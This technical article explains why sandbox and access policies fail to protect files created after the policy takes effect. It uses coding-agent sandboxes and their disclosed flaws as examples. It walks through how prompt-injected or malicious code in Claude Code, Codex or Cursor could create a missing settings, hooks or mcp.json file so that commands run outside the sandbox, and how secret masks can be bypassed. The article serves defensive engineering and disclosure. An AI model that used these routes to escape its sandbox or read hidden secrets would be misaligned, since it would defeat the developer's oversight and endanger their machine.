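# Security policies that fail for resources created after the policy was set

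## When a rule starts to apply to a resource

A security policy is a set of rules about which users and programs may read, change or run the resources on a computer system. Operating systems, container platforms and databases all enforce such policies. People usually write a policy with existing resources in mind, but the system keeps acquiring new ones, such as files, directories, containers and database tables. A *later resource* is one that did not exist when the policy took effect. Whether a policy covers later resources depends mostly on when the system attaches a rule to the resource it protects.

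Suppose a developer keeps a web application's code in a folder named `project` and uses a coding agent, an AI program that edits files and runs commands for the developer. The agent's software reads `project/settings.json` whenever it starts, and that file can list commands to run immediately. The developer doesn't want the agent to write its own settings, so the policy allows writes to `project` but denies writes to `project/settings.json`. The settings file doesn't exist yet, and whether the agent can create it depends on how the system enforces the denial. Before version 2.1.2, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code could create the file, according to the CVE Program's *Claude Code Has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws.

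### Why the agent runs in a sandbox

Coding agents read material that strangers can write, such as bug reports, web pages and the documentation of downloaded code, and they act with the authority of the person who started them. Text planted in that material can redirect the model, an attack called prompt injection. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) argues that defences inside the model make this attack less likely to succeed but don't prevent it, so the system around the model has to limit what a compromised agent can do.

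Anthropic first asked developers to approve each step. Users approved roughly 93% of the prompts and paid less attention the more of them they saw, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. The company then added a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces around the commands the agent runs. On macOS it uses Seatbelt, a kernel sandbox that checks paths against a profile at each operation. On Linux it uses bubblewrap, a tool that gives a process its own view of the filesystem, assembled from mounts (a mount attaches a file or a directory tree at a chosen path). Inside the sandbox, commands can read files and write to the project, but by default they cannot reach the network. Permission prompts fell by 84%. Nobody looks at most individual writes any more, so the rule about `settings.json` has to hold without human review.

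### Paths, file objects and the right to create

A path such as `project/settings.json` is only a string. To find the file, the kernel (the core of the operating system) walks the path one component at a time and looks up each name in the directory before it. A directory entry pairs a name with a file object, or *inode*. The inode fields listed in Debian's *inode(7)* include the owner, the permission bits, the size, several timestamps, and a count of the names that lead to the inode, but not the names themselves. Permissions therefore belong to the object and don't change when it is renamed. One object can also have several names at once.

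This scheme cannot store a permission for a file that does not exist. The lookup fails if a directory in the middle of the path is missing, but a missing last component is not necessarily an error because, in the words of the Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)*, "maybe we are just creating it". The kernel then checks the parent directory, and the attempt fails if the process lacks write access there, according to *open(2)*, the same manual's entry for the call that opens and creates files. The agent has write access to `project`, which it needs for its work, and that access lets it create any file there, including `settings.json`.

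Deleting a file likewise requires write access to the directory that contains it, not to the file itself, according to Arch Linux's *unlink(2)*. So if a developer creates an empty `settings.json` and marks it read-only, the agent can still delete it and create another with the same name. On Unix systems, setting the sticky bit on a directory allows only the file's owner, the directory's owner and privileged processes to delete a file in it. This doesn't stop the agent, because it runs as the developer, who owns both the file and the directory.

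### Three moments

A system can tie one kind of rule to a file when the policy takes effect, another when a process creates the file, and a third when a process uses it.

- A *snapshot rule* is one that the system turns into a fixed list of existing objects when the policy takes effect.
- A *creation rule* gives a new object its permissions or security label at the moment of creation, sometimes by inheritance from the parent directory.
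- A *name rule* applies to a path or a pattern, and the system checks it again at every access.

The table shows what happens to `settings.json` under each kind of rule. In the last column, the agent writes the file elsewhere in the project and then moves it to the protected path.

| Kind of rule | File is missing, agent creates it | Agent deletes the file and recreates it | Agent moves a file in |
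|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot rule | Creation succeeds, because the rule had no object to attach to | Succeeds if the rule was a read-only permission on the old file; fails if a mount covers the file | Succeeds if the path was empty; the file brings the permissions it had elsewhere |
| Creation rule | The file gets its permissions at birth, but the agent can still write the first contents | The new file gets its permissions afresh, with the same weakness | The rule does not run, because a move creates no new object |
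| Name rule | Refused | Refused at the deletion | Refused, provided the system checks the destination of a move |

Bubblewrap is the reason for the split result in the snapshot row. It can lay a read-only mount over an existing file, and the kernel prevents processes inside the sandbox from deleting a mount point. But the mount exists only in the sandbox's *mount namespace*, its private list of mounts. A process in any other namespace with ordinary write access to the folder can delete or rename the file, and according to the Linux man-pages' *mount_namespaces(7)*, the mount then disappears from the sandbox as well. Linux before version 3.18 blocked such deletions, but this was changed partly because it let one user block updates to a more privileged user's files by mounting something over them. The developer in the example could easily miss that deleting `settings.json` from an ordinary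 terminal in the middle of a session also removes the agent's restriction, and that the next `settings.json` is a later resource.

The weakness in the creation row comes from a detail of how Unix creates files. Permission bits govern only later attempts to open the file, so the call that creates a read-only file may still return a handle that can write to it, as the Linux man-pages point out. Suppose the rule is that every new file at this path starts out read-only. The agent creates `settings.json`, fills it through the handle it already has, and leaves behind a file that is properly read-only and has the wrong contents. Permission bits set at creation are better at keeping other users away from a new file than at restraining the process that made it. As for moves, they change directory entries and leave the inode alone. (A move between two filesystems is really a copy followed by a deletion,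 and there the rule does run.)

Name rules do best in the table, with some caveats. For files, a check at use mostly happens at opening. A process that has opened a file holds a descriptor, which stays valid even if the path later disappears or leads to a different file, so the check does not cover descriptors that a process already holds. An existing file has a stored name to compare with the rule, but a new file has only the spelling in the request, and the default macOS filesystem treats upper and lower case as the same. Commey's prototype, which checks paths at use, therefore ignores case when matching rules. An early version protected the files below a named folder but let a program move another folder that already contained files to the protected name. The corrected version also protects the folder's own name.

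### Two directions of harm

In the running example, the agent creates a settings file that a trusted program will act on, which is a failure of *integrity*. The settings file is a *handoff file*, meaning a file written inside a sandbox that a program outside it later runs or acts on. Editor tasks, git configuration and the interpreter in a Python virtual environment can also be handoff files. The agent writes only where it is allowed to and never crosses the sandbox boundary. The damage happens when the developer next starts a program that reads the file with the developer's full authority.

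Commey ran eight scripted attacks of this type against a sandbox modelled on those of deployed agents, and all eight succeeded. The sandbox allowed writes only to the project and a temporary directory, but it protected no paths inside the project, so the result is weak evidence about products that do. It does show that restricting writes to a folder does not, by itself, prevent attacks through files that other programs later use from that folder.

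The dangerous file can also come from outside. Anthropic describes a case in which a developer clones a repository that already contains a settings file with a command in it. Claude Code read project settings at startup, before asking whether the developer trusted the folder, so the command ran without the developer's consent. Anthropic fixed this by having Claude Code wait for the developer's answer before reading the file.

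*Confidentiality* fails in the opposite direction, when someone else creates a secret that the confined process can read. An hour into the session, the developer might add a file, `project/.env`, containing a database password, or a tool might save an access token in the home directory. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing* documentation, the sandboxed shell in Claude Code can by default read the entire computer except for certain denied directories, so it can read a new token immediately unless the token is saved in one of those directories. The same settings let the developer deny reads across the whole home directory and re-allow only the project. Because that rule covers a directory rather than a list of known secrets, it also protects a token saved next week at an unforeseen path elsewhere in the home directory. The new `project/.env` stays readable because it is inside the re-allowed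 project.

Who created the file matters here. Commey's prototype holds an agent's attempt to read a likely credential file until a person approves it, but exempts a file that the agent itself wrote and that hasn't changed since, because reading back its own output discloses nothing. The exemption would make no sense for integrity, since `settings.json` is dangerous because the agent wrote it. The remedies therefore differ too. Limiting what the agent may create does not protect a password that the developer typed in, and ordinary file permissions do little to protect it either, because the agent runs under the developer's account and gets the owner's permissions.

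### Default deny around an open folder

An allow-list names what a process may do, and the system refuses everything else, which is called *default deny*. A deny-list names only what the system should refuse. Security engineers generally prefer default deny because omissions are easier to notice. If an allow-list leaves out something a program needs, the program fails and somebody complains. An omission from a deny-list causes no trouble in normal work, so it may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it.

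The policy for `project` is default deny when one looks at the whole machine, since the agent can write nowhere except in the folder. Inside the folder the default is the reverse. `settings.json` is a *deny exception*, a path closed inside a larger area that is open to writing, and a set of deny exceptions is a deny-list. Let *W* be all the paths in the writable folder, *D* the deny exceptions, and *E* the paths that exist when the policy takes effect. The intended rule for a write to a path *p* is:

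allow if *p* is in *W* and *p* is not in *D*

A snapshot rule can attach only to things that exist, so what the system enforces is:

allow if *p* is in *W* and *p* is not in both *D* and *E*

In the example, *D* contains only `project/settings.json`, which is not in *E*. The enforced policy therefore has no exceptions, although its text lists one. This is the *first-creation gap*, in which a process can freely create a protected path because the protection applies only once the path exists. Checking the name at use closes this gap, but a new file at a dangerous path that the author never put in *D* is unprotected under either formula.

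Recent designs for confining agents are layered in the same way. The strict policy in *Permission Denied* (2026), which evaluates coding agents in hardened environments, makes the system directories read-only and allows writes only to a short list of places, including the workspace and the agent's own directory, such as `~/.claude` or `~/.codex`, where new configuration files can appear. Allowing those writes may do no harm on a test machine that nobody uses afterwards, but on a developer's laptop it would leave the running example unprotected. Commey's prototype runs each program under a Seatbelt profile that starts by denying everything. The profile then opens the workspace and applies 26 default path rules to it, allowing any workspace path that matches none of them. The opening line of the profile correctly describes the default for the machine, but an auditor can't tell from it whether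 a new file in the project is protected.

Engineers have five main ways to handle files created after a policy was set. Masking covers each listed path with a mount before the agent starts, using an empty placeholder where a file is missing. Name checking compares the path with the rules each time a process accesses a file, whether or not the file existed earlier. A third approach attaches permissions or a label to every file as it is created, so that no file exists without them even briefly. A fourth, stricter approach lets the agent create files only in places that the policy declares, which restores denial as the default inside the folder. The fifth lets the agent create any file but holds the results for review before any trusted program reads them.

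## Masking listed paths before the agent starts

On Linux, Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex both protect listed files with mounts that bubblewrap sets up before a command runs. This is a snapshot rule, since bubblewrap fixes the list of mounts at launch and the kernel applies it until the command ends. It protects existing files well, but when a listed file is missing, the sandbox can either leave the path open or block it with a dummy object, and both choices have caused problems.

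### How bubblewrap builds the view

Bubblewrap fills a command's private list of mounts in order. It mostly uses *bind mounts*, which make an existing file or directory appear at a chosen path, read-only if desired. OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026), which documents the helper program that runs Codex's commands on Linux, gives the sequence. Applied to the `project` folder, it goes as follows:

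1. Bubblewrap mounts the entire filesystem at its usual place, read-only.
2. It mounts `project` over itself, writable.
3. It mounts each protected path inside `project` over itself, read-only. In Codex these include `.git`, which holds the version history and git's own configuration, and `.codex`, which holds Codex's settings for the project.
4. It starts the command inside the finished view, with a separate process list and, if the policy restricts the network, without direct network access.

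Later mounts cover earlier ones, and Codex mounts broad paths before narrow ones, so the narrowest rule applies. If a policy makes `/repo` writable, blocks access to `/repo/a` and makes `/repo/a/b` writable again, a command can write to `/repo/a/b` but cannot open anything else under `/repo/a`. To block reading as well as writing, Codex covers a directory with an empty, read-only, in-memory filesystem and a file with substitute data, according to OpenAI's *linux sandbox*. The real contents stay on disk, but the command cannot see them.

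A mount on a directory also covers files created there later. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the protection of `.git` and `.codex` as recursive. If `project/.codex` exists when the command starts, the command can't create `project/.codex/config.toml`, even though nobody listed that file. The first-creation gap therefore opens only if the protected path or one of its parent directories is missing when the command starts.

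A mount needs an existing object to attach to. The kernel looks up the target path, and if it finds nothing, the mount fails. Codex's bubblewrap code at first checked that every target existed and refused to start the sandbox otherwise. This was too strict for writable folders, for example in configurations that people shared between Windows and its Linux subsystem, so Codex now skips missing writable folders, according to OpenAI's *linux-sandbox*. This is safe because such a folder would lie in the read-only filesystem from step 1, so the command can't write to it even if somebody creates it later. Skipping a missing *protected* path would leave it writable, because it lies inside the writable folder from step 2 and needs its own mount to be protected.

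### The case for mounts

The best argument for mounts is that they work on an ordinary Linux machine without special rights. Normally only an administrator can mount anything. Bubblewrap gets around this with a *user namespace*, a kernel feature that gives a process administrator-like powers over its own private resources, such as its list of mounts, but no extra powers over the rest of the machine. The method doesn't require loading a kernel module, rebuilding the kernel, or changing the programs inside the sandbox.

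Mounts also apply to every process that a sandboxed command starts. If the agent runs `npm test`, which starts a script, which starts a program the developer has never heard of, the same files are read-only for all of them. A filter that inspects the command beforehand would have to predict what `npm test` will do, but the kernel can enforce the mounts without that prediction. The boundary holds, in Anthropic's words, "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests". Some file operations are slightly slower, according to Anthropic.

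Developers can run sandboxed agents from their own accounts, but an administrator may first have to do some one-time setup. Installing bubblewrap on Ubuntu takes an administrator's password. Codex includes a copy for machines without it, but OpenAI warns that this copy works only where ordinary users may create user namespaces. Ubuntu 24.04 and later versions block bubblewrap from creating them by default through AppArmor, a kernel access-control system, so an administrator has to add an exception. Some environments, such as unprivileged containers, remain difficult because bubblewrap cannot mount a fresh view of the process list there. The Claude Code setting that works around this weakens the sandbox.

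If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. Anyone who depends on the masks should set `sandbox.failIfUnavailable`, which makes Claude Code exit instead.

The mounts restrict only processes started inside the sandbox, which in Claude Code are shell commands and their descendants. The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside the sandbox and follow separate permission rules. To protect a file such as `settings.json`, the developer therefore needs both the mask and a permission rule that covers the same file. Most of the helper programs that Claude Code starts by itself also run outside the sandbox, with the developer's full access.

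### Missing files in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor

The settings file in the running example is one of two that Claude Code reads from a project's `.claude` directory, `settings.json` and `settings.local.json`. Before version 2.1.2, Claude Code's bubblewrap sandbox made that directory writable and `settings.local.json` read-only, but it didn't protect `settings.json` if the file was missing at startup. According to the CVE Program, malicious code in the sandbox could create the missing file and add *hooks*, commands that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox at set moments such as the start of a session.

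The CVE Program's entry for this flaw, CVE-2026-25725, rates its severity at 7.7 out of 10. A researcher with the username edbr reported it, and users with automatic updates already had the fix when the entry appeared in February 2026, according to GitHub's advisory of the same day. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation. A tester trying the sandbox on a project that already had a `settings.json` would have found both files protected, so a test for this kind of flaw has to start from an empty folder.

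The limitation affected more than one file. Claude Code builds its sandbox on an open-source package, Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which denies writes to a built-in list of dangerous paths regardless of the user's settings. These *mandatory deny paths* include shell startup files, git configuration and editor folders. According to the package's README of late 2025, the list protected only files that already existed on Linux. *Preserve ENOENT for missing mandatory deny paths* (n01e0, 2026), a proposed change to the package, later cited this limitation. Users who had not read the README would have seen `.bashrc` or `.vscode` on the list and assumed that the sandbox protected those paths.

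Codex had the same gap in its own settings folder. It protected an existing `project/.codex`, but if the folder was missing, the agent could create it and write `.codex/config.toml` without the approval required for later changes to the file. On 26 March 2026, OpenAI fixed what its engineers called a first-creation gap in pull request 15067 (a proposed code change). Codex now protects `.codex` whether or not it exists. The engineers deliberately kept the change small. It applies only to the `.codex` folder at the top of the project, restricts writing but not reading, and does not override a rule the user has already written for that exact path.

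The same pull request also changed the macOS rules, although Seatbelt can deny a path that does not exist yet. Apparently Codex had passed Seatbelt the rule only when the folder existed. A sandbox that checks names at every access can still leave a newly created path unprotected if the program that writes its rules covers only paths that already exist.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, had this gap in its approval prompts. In versions below 1.3.9, the agent could write files in the workspace without the user's approval unless it was editing an existing *dotfile*, a file whose name begins with a dot and which often holds configuration. It could create new dotfiles without approval, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54135* (2025). If the workspace had no `.cursor/mcp.json`, which configures external tools for the agent, an attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent create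 it, and could then run code on the user's machine. Cursor's check didn't involve mounts or Linux. It seems to have been meant to protect the contents of existing configuration files, although the first version of a handoff file is as dangerous as any later one.

### Blocking a name with a placeholder

A sandbox can protect a missing path by putting something there before the command starts. Codex uses `/dev/null`, a special file that is always empty and discards whatever a program writes to it. If a protected path inside the writable folder is missing, Codex mounts `/dev/null` on the first missing part of the path. For example, if `.codex` is missing, Codex mounts `/dev/null` at `.codex`. A command that tries to create the folder then fails because the name is already taken, and a command that tries to write `.codex/config.toml` fails because `.codex` is not a directory.

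Covering the first missing part of a path with a placeholder can block more than the rule's author intended. Suppose a developer blocks `project/build/keys/release.pem`, but `build` doesn't exist yet because nobody has compiled the program. The placeholder goes at `project/build`, so the compiler cannot create its output folder there. The developer can avoid this by creating the directories first or by choosing a path whose parents always exist.

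Placeholders also affect ordinary programs. Linux programs often behave differently depending on whether a file exists, and mounts alone cannot express what n01e0 described as "this path should remain missing, but must not be creatable". The sandbox runtime had been using placeholders for its mandatory deny paths, and git treated them as part of the project. The user vitaliyslion reported that devices with names such as `.bashrc`, `.gitconfig`, `.idea` and `.vscode` appeared in the top folder of the repository for every sandboxed command. `git status` listed them as new files. `git add .`, which collects all changes for the next commit, stopped at the first one with an error saying it "can only add regular files, symbolic links or git-directories".

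In April 2026 n01e0 proposed, in pull request 227, to use placeholders only for paths that the user had listed. If a path on the built-in list was missing, the runtime would do nothing, and programs would again see that the file was absent. vitaliyslion applied the same logic to an installed copy, and git worked normally. A reasonable argument for the change is that users who have configured nothing don't expect `git add` to fail, while those who asked for a path to be blocked can tolerate an odd file there. But the proposal would reopen the first-creation gap for the built-in list, which contains the files that the package's developers considered dangerous enough to protect by default, and users who never configured anything would be the least likely to notice. The proposal was still open in June 2026.

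In October 2026, Claude Code's sandbox put an empty, read-only placeholder file at each missing protected file path while a command ran and removed it afterwards, according to Anthropic. Because the placeholder is a regular file, it should avoid git's complaint about devices, although git may still list it as new while the command runs.

If something kills the session before cleanup, the empty files stay in the project. Each later session treats them as existing protected files and mounts them read-only again. If the developer then clicks "Yes, and don't ask again" on a permission prompt, Claude Code can't save the choice because an empty dummy file occupies `.claude/settings.local.json`. Since version 2.1.257, the diagnostic command `claude doctor` lists the leftover files. Earlier versions gave no warning about them.

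Anthropic tells users to delete the leftovers only while no other Claude Code session is running in the project. Deleting a file from an ordinary terminal also removes a sandbox's mount on it, so a cleanup in one window could remove the protection from a session in another.

### Git folders

For `.git`, a placeholder can do more damage than for a settings file. Git finds the repository by looking for `.git` in the current folder and then in each folder above it. If `project` is a subfolder of a larger repository, it has no `.git` of its own, and a dummy object by that name can make git stop searching in the wrong place. Nor does the sandbox fully contain the effect. Bubblewrap has to create a target for the mount, and because the writable `project` in the sandbox is the real folder on the disk, the target appears there too, where the developer's editor and terminal can see it. (vitaliyslion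 saw no placeholders in an ordinary shell, perhaps because the runtime had already removed them.)

For this reason Codex stopped masking a missing `.git` on Linux on 27 April 2026, in pull request 19772. The explanation in OpenAI's *Commit Graph*, the log of changes to the program, treats each protected folder differently:

| Folder missing at launch | Codex on Linux | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
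| `.git` | No placeholder, so a command can create it | A placeholder can change which repository git finds |
| `.agents` | No placeholder, so a command can create it | Git would be unaffected, but a dummy project folder would still appear on the real disk |
| `.codex` | Placeholder | Creating the first project settings has to go through approval |
| A path in the user's own rule | Placeholder | The user asked for the restriction |

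Blocking `.codex` when it is missing is easy to defend, because Codex applies the settings in that folder and a project without one loses little if the name is blocked. Leaving a missing `.git` open creates a real risk, because a new `.git` folder can contain configuration and hooks that git will use the next time somebody runs it there, outside the sandbox. An existing repository is not exposed, since its `.git` is read-only while Codex runs. Someone starting a new project in an empty folder can avoid the risk by creating the repository before starting the agent. The case for leaving `.agents` open is weaker, since OpenAI's engineers wrote that masking it would not interfere with git.

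Claude Code handles a related danger differently. Git can also treat a folder without `.git` as a repository if it directly contains a file named `HEAD` and directories named `objects` and `refs`. (This is a *bare repository*, a form that servers often use.) On Linux, the sandbox deletes any of these three that appear at the top of the working directory while a command is running. This avoids placeholders, but the files can exist for a short time, and the sandbox can also delete legitimate work. For example, if a sandboxed command sets up a game project with a top-level directory named `objects`, the sandbox will apparently remove that directory.

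Some git operations fail even when every protected file exists and every mount works as intended. When a developer switches branches or merges, git replaces files that differ between the two versions. If the repository contains files under `.claude/skills`, one of Claude Code's protected folders, git cannot replace them inside the sandbox, and the merge fails with "unable to unlink old". Anthropic advises running the git command outside the sandbox. The developer should first check which protected files the merge will change, because outside the sandbox it can write to all of them.

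Users cannot exempt individual protected paths in Claude Code. A rule that permits writing to a protected path has no effect, and the only way to lift the protection is to turn off filesystem isolation. In Codex, by contrast, users can override the read-only protection that the built-in `:workspace` permissions profile gives `.codex`, according to OpenAI's *Permissions* documentation from July 2026. OpenAI recommends that custom profiles extend a built-in one, because a profile written from scratch does not inherit these protections.

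OpenAI's documentation has not always kept up with the program. In May 2026, OpenAI still described `.codex` as read-only "when it exists as a directory", although pull request 15067 had changed that behaviour two months earlier. An administrator who needs to know what happens to a missing folder should test it on the installed version.

### Patterns and later secrets

Masks also keep secrets away from an agent, and developers usually want to specify the files to mask with a pattern. They often store passwords and access keys in files whose names end in `.env`, with one for each part of a large project, and the pattern `**/*.env` matches all such files at any depth. A mount needs a definite path, so on Linux the sandbox must first expand the pattern into a list of matching paths.

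Claude Code at one time failed to mask listed paths properly. *A Deny Read Bug in Claude Code's Bubblewrap Sandbox*, by impactaky, describes how deny-read rules containing a wildcard left files open to shell commands under some conditions. Anthropic's example settings for hiding sensitive files contained such a rule. Anthropic fixed the bug in version 2.1.40.

Codex gained this kind of rule for sandboxed commands in April 2026, in pull request 18096. Before it launches the sandbox, it uses a program named ripgrep to search the project for matching files, then masks every match. The search includes hidden files and files that git ignores. Ripgrep normally skips both, and `.env` files tend to be both. If a match is a symbolic link (a file that only points to another path), Codex also masks the file it points to. According to OpenAI, Codex uses its own search routine if ripgrep isn't installed,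 and refuses to build the sandbox if the search fails in any other way. Refusing is the right choice, since a failed search would otherwise produce an empty list and leave every secret readable.

Searching a large project can take time, so Codex lets the user limit the depth with a setting, `glob_scan_max_depth`. Anthropic's sandbox runtime also has a depth setting, for its search for protected files in subfolders. In Codex, a file directly in `project` is at depth 1, a file one folder down is at depth 2, and so on. (OpenAI's documentation offers the patterns `*.env`, `*/*.env` and `*/*/*.env` as an alternative to a search of depth 3, which fits this way of counting.) With a depth limit of *m*, Codex masks a path *p* only under three conditions:

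mask if *p* matches the pattern, and *p* exists at launch, and depth(*p*) ≤ *m*

The policy's author writes the pattern and the depth limit. The second condition comes from the way mounts work and appears nowhere in the policy. For the pattern `**/*.env` and a limit of 2, which is the value in OpenAI's own example from April 2026, the result is as follows:

| File | Depth | Exists at launch | Can the command read it? |
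|---|---|---|---|
| `project/.env` | 1 | Yes | No |
| `project/api/production.env` | 2 | Yes | No |
| `project/services/api/.env` | 3 | Yes | Yes, because the search stopped above it |
| `project/web/.env`, created a minute later | 2 | No | Yes, because it was not on the list |
| `project/.env.local` | 1 | Yes | Yes, because its name does not end in `.env` |

Raising the limit to 3 would hide the third file, but no limit would hide the fourth. The explicit patterns wouldn't hide it either, because Codex expands them at launch too.

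How long the new file stays readable depends on the command. Codex makes the list each time it launches a sandbox to run a command, so the file should be masked for any command started after it appears. The list for a ten-second test run is never more than ten seconds old, but a development server that the agent starts in the morning still has the morning's list in the afternoon. Claude Code also updates its sandbox between commands. For example, if a symbolic link appears at a protected settings path during a session, the file it points to becomes read-only from the next command.

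Making a new list for every command protects secrets much better than it protects handoff files. If the developer adds a password between two commands, the sandbox hides it from the second. But if the first command creates a handoff file, the harm is already done, and making the file read-only for the next command only preserves what the attacker wrote. A sandbox that frequently refreshes its masks still needs placeholders or some other way to stop the first command from creating the file.

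An existing `.env` file can also lose its mask while a command is running. Many editors save a file by writing the new version under a temporary name and then moving it over the old one. When a developer saves `.env` this way, the old file disappears, along with the mount that masked it in the sandbox. A command that is still running can then read the new file, which may contain a new password. The developer can prevent this by stopping long-running sandboxed commands before changing a secret.

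Reviewers can easily overlook a policy's depth limit. Two policies that both block `**/*.env` can hide different files if their depth limits differ, so a reviewer has to compare the limits as well as the patterns. In April 2026 OpenAI's engineers found that Codex lost the depth limit when it converted permissions from one internal format to another. A policy copied from a running session and resubmitted could then behave differently, although its visible rules looked the same. OpenAI described the setting as "security-relevant" and changed the conversion to preserve it.

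If the developer can choose where to store secrets, a rule for a whole directory avoids most of these problems. Suppose all the `.env` files are in `project/secrets`, the directory exists before the agent starts, and the policy denies read access to it. Codex covers the directory with an empty filesystem, which hides any file the developer later adds there from a running command, whatever the file's depth or name, including `.env.local`. Saving a file from an editor doesn't remove the mask either, because the mount is on the directory and the editor replaces only a file inside it. The developer has to make the project's programs look for their secrets in that directory, and any test that needs a real password will fail inside the sandbox.

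## Checking names each time a file is touched

Unlike a mask, which covers only the files that exist when a command starts, a name rule also covers files created later. The system stores the rule as text and compares it with a path each time a process tries to use that path. The formula for writes therefore no longer depends on *E*, the set of existing files, and the system enforces the policy as written.

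If a policy denies writes to `project/settings.json`, the kernel blocks both creating the file and editing it later. Deleting the file from an ordinary terminal would remove a mask, but the rule still applies to the next file with that name. The rule needs no placeholder file on disk, so there is none to interfere with git. A pattern such as `**/*.env` also covers matching files at depths and in folders that its author didn't anticipate.

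### What the kernel compares

Programs often ask for a file by a relative name, such as `settings.json` in the current directory, and that directory may have been renamed since the program entered it. AppArmor, the Linux access-control system that Ubuntu uses to restrict bubblewrap, bases its rules on paths, so the kernel has to work out the file's full path before it can apply a rule. According to its developers' *AppArmor FAQ* (2007), the kernel first finds the file, then builds the path backwards from it, one parent directory at a time, up to the root. It cannot save the path for later because any directory in it could be renamed.

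The check differs slightly with the operation:

- When a process opens an existing file, the kernel compares the file's current path with the rules.
- When a process creates a file, there is no object to start from, so the kernel takes the path of the parent directory and adds the requested name. It refuses before the file exists.
- When a process renames a file, there are two paths to check. An agent that writes `draft.json` and moves it to `settings.json` needs permission at both names.

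Somebody could rename or delete the file between the lookup and the check. AppArmor's developers considered this harmless, since the rule applies to the name the file has when it is checked. If the file has been deleted by then, the kernel acts as if it had never found it. Files that a process already has open are an exception, because programs often delete a temporary file and keep using it. Matching strings is slower than comparing labels, but according to the FAQ, AppArmor's slowdown was a single-digit percentage.

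### Seatbelt

On macOS, a process applies a Seatbelt profile to itself and cannot remove it afterwards. *Sandboxing on macOS* (2024) describes how the system enforces the profile. A library compiles the profile into simple instructions, and the kernel attaches them to the process. The kernel has about 300 hooks, which are points where it calls a security module before continuing. When the process tries to create a file, Seatbelt evaluates a policy that covers every process on the machine and then the process's own profile. If either denies the operation, the call fails.

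A profile can describe paths with three filters. `literal` matches one exact path, `subpath` matches a directory and everything below it, and `regex` matches any path that fits a regular expression. Rules for the running example might look like this:

```
(deny file-write* (literal "/Users/ana/project/settings.json"))
(deny file-write* (subpath "/Users/ana/project/.codex"))
(deny file-read*  (regex #"^/Users/ana/project/.*\.env$"))
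```

Whether a rule protects a file depends on the operation it denies as well as the path. In *Apple's Sandbox Guide*, fG! (2011) traced `file-write*` to the kernel functions for opening files, making directories, creating links, renaming and deleting, so one rule covers all the ways of putting something at a name. On Mac OS X 10.6.8, fG! found that programs could still write to a file when a profile denied only the narrower `file-write-data`, even though the name suggests it would protect the file's contents. Anyone writing a profile should therefore test that the forbidden write fails.

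A rule for a protected directory has to cover both the directory's name and everything beneath it. If it covers only the exact path `project/.codex` and the folder already exists, the agent can still write `config.toml` inside. If it covers only paths beneath `project/.codex/`, the agent could move a folder it filled elsewhere to `project/.codex`. An early version of Commey's prototype had this second mistake. OpenAI's fix of March 2026 makes Seatbelt deny writes to both. A `subpath` rule should be enough by itself, since it includes the directory, but an explicit second rule takes only one line.

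With these filters, Codex protects more on macOS than on Linux. On macOS it denies writes to `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` in the project even if none of them exists, but on Linux it leaves `.git` and `.agents` unprotected when they are missing. Codex also turns `**/*.env` into a regular expression for Seatbelt instead of a list of matches. A Linux command could read `project/web/.env` because the file appeared a minute after launch, but on macOS the regular expression should make it unreadable.

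The main risk of using Seatbelt is Apple's lack of support. A reply in the Apple developer forum thread *sandbox-exec file-write behaves unexpectedly* warns that "the sandbox profile format is not documented for third party use". According to gastown.dev, Claude Code, Codex and the Chromium browser use Seatbelt anyway, and Apple is unlikely to remove it because its own services depend on it.

### AppArmor and unveil

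An AppArmor profile lists the files a program may use, as full paths with shell wildcards, and AppArmor refuses access to the rest. Patterns that allow access cover files created later, just as patterns that deny it do. A web server whose profile allows reading `/srv/htdocs/**` needs no profile change to serve a page added next year. It can also serve a database backup that somebody leaves in that folder by mistake.

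On OpenBSD, a security-focused Unix system, a program can restrict its own access to files with a call named `unveil`. The first call hides the whole filesystem except for one path, and later calls reveal more paths. Each call grants some combination of read, write, execute and create permission. If more than one rule covers a file, the most specific one applies. Suppose a program unveils `project` with full permissions and `project/settings.json` as read-only. If the settings file doesn't exist yet, the program cannot create it later, because the system records the file by name within its directory.

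Directories work differently. According to OpenBSD's *unveil* manual page, the system records a directory as it is at the time of the call, and if somebody removes and recreates it, the new one "will appear to not exist". This happens because the kernel stores a reference to the directory object itself. OpenBSD's *Intermediate "Hidden" unveils* gives an example in which revealing `/home/beck/Downloads` makes the kernel store four such references, one for each directory from the root down. `unveil` therefore applies a name rule to files and a snapshot rule to directories. The snapshot fails safely here because the program loses access instead of gaining it, but a build tool that deletes and recreates its own unveiled output folder would stop working. If a directory in the middle of the path is missing, the call returns an error, so the developer finds out immediately.

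| System | File missing when the rule is set | Directory deleted and recreated | Who sets the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt | Rule applies when somebody creates it | Rule applies to the new directory | The process, before it starts work |
| AppArmor | Rule applies when somebody creates it | Rule applies to the new directory | An administrator |
| `unveil` | Rule applies when somebody creates it | New directory appears not to exist | The program's own code |

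`unveil` would not confine a coding agent anyway, because an agent does most of its work by starting other programs. When a process replaces itself with another program, the new program starts with no `unveil` restrictions.

### Names against labels

Linux developers argued about path rules for more than a year after Novell, which owned AppArmor, proposed adding it to the kernel. Much of the opposition came from developers of SELinux, which bases its decisions on a label given to each file. In the mailing-list thread *AppArmor - Overview*, Stephen Smalley (2006) of the US National Security Agency replied to Novell's Crispin Cowan that administrators would misread AppArmor profiles. If a profile doesn't mention `/etc/shadow`, the file with the password data, the program cannot open the file by that name. But another path that the profile does allow might lead to the same file, so an administrator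 could wrongly conclude from the profile that the program cannot get at the passwords.

Neil Brown, another participant, thought this missed the purpose of AppArmor, which was to keep programs to their intended behaviour. "Objects aren't the point", Brown wrote. "Paths are." Smalley answered that a program opening `/etc/shadow` needs the real password file, not just any file with that name. Each is right about some files. Claude Code looks for its settings by name and applies whatever file it finds there, so a handoff file is dangerous because of its name. A password needs protection under any filename, because a copy of `.env` saved as `notes.txt` discloses the same secret. The AppArmor developers conceded much of this, writing that labels are a good approach for secrecy and that path rules put more emphasis on integrity.

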